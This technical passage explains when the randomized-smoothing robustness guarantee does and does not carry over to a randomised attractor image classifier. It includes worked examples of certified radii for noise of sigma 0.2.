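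A randomised attractor classifier also uses noise and many runs, but the theorem does not apply to it as it stands. The proof needs Gaussian noise of a known size on the input itself, followed by a vote on the labels. Repeated augmented passes can break these conditions in several ways:

- Random shifts and rotations are no substitute for Gaussian noise. They move the clean and the attacked image in the same way, so the perturbation is still present in every copy and could change every vote.
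- Noise added only after the first pass may come too late. If that pass stretches the perturbation by a factor L, the proved radius shrinks by the same factor.
- Averaging the end images and classifying the average is not a vote. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.1 could still change the average by up to 0.16 in every pixel, or 40 brightness steps, and the theorem places no limit on how the classifier reacts to that.

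A designer could restore the guarantee by adding Gaussian noise to the input first, running any number of passes, classifying each end image and taking a vote. The passes then count as part of the classifier. In the example with attractors at −1 and 1, with noise of σ = 0.2, about 84% of the runs that start at 0.2 end at the attractor at 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, the proved radius is 0.2, the same as the distance to the border at 0.

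For a handwritten digit, 500 runs that all gave the same class would prove robustness within a radius of about 0.44 at σ = 0.2, with 99.9% confidence. That radius covers a change of four brightness steps in every pixel. The passes would improve on a plain denoiser only if they made the runs agree more often on the correct class.
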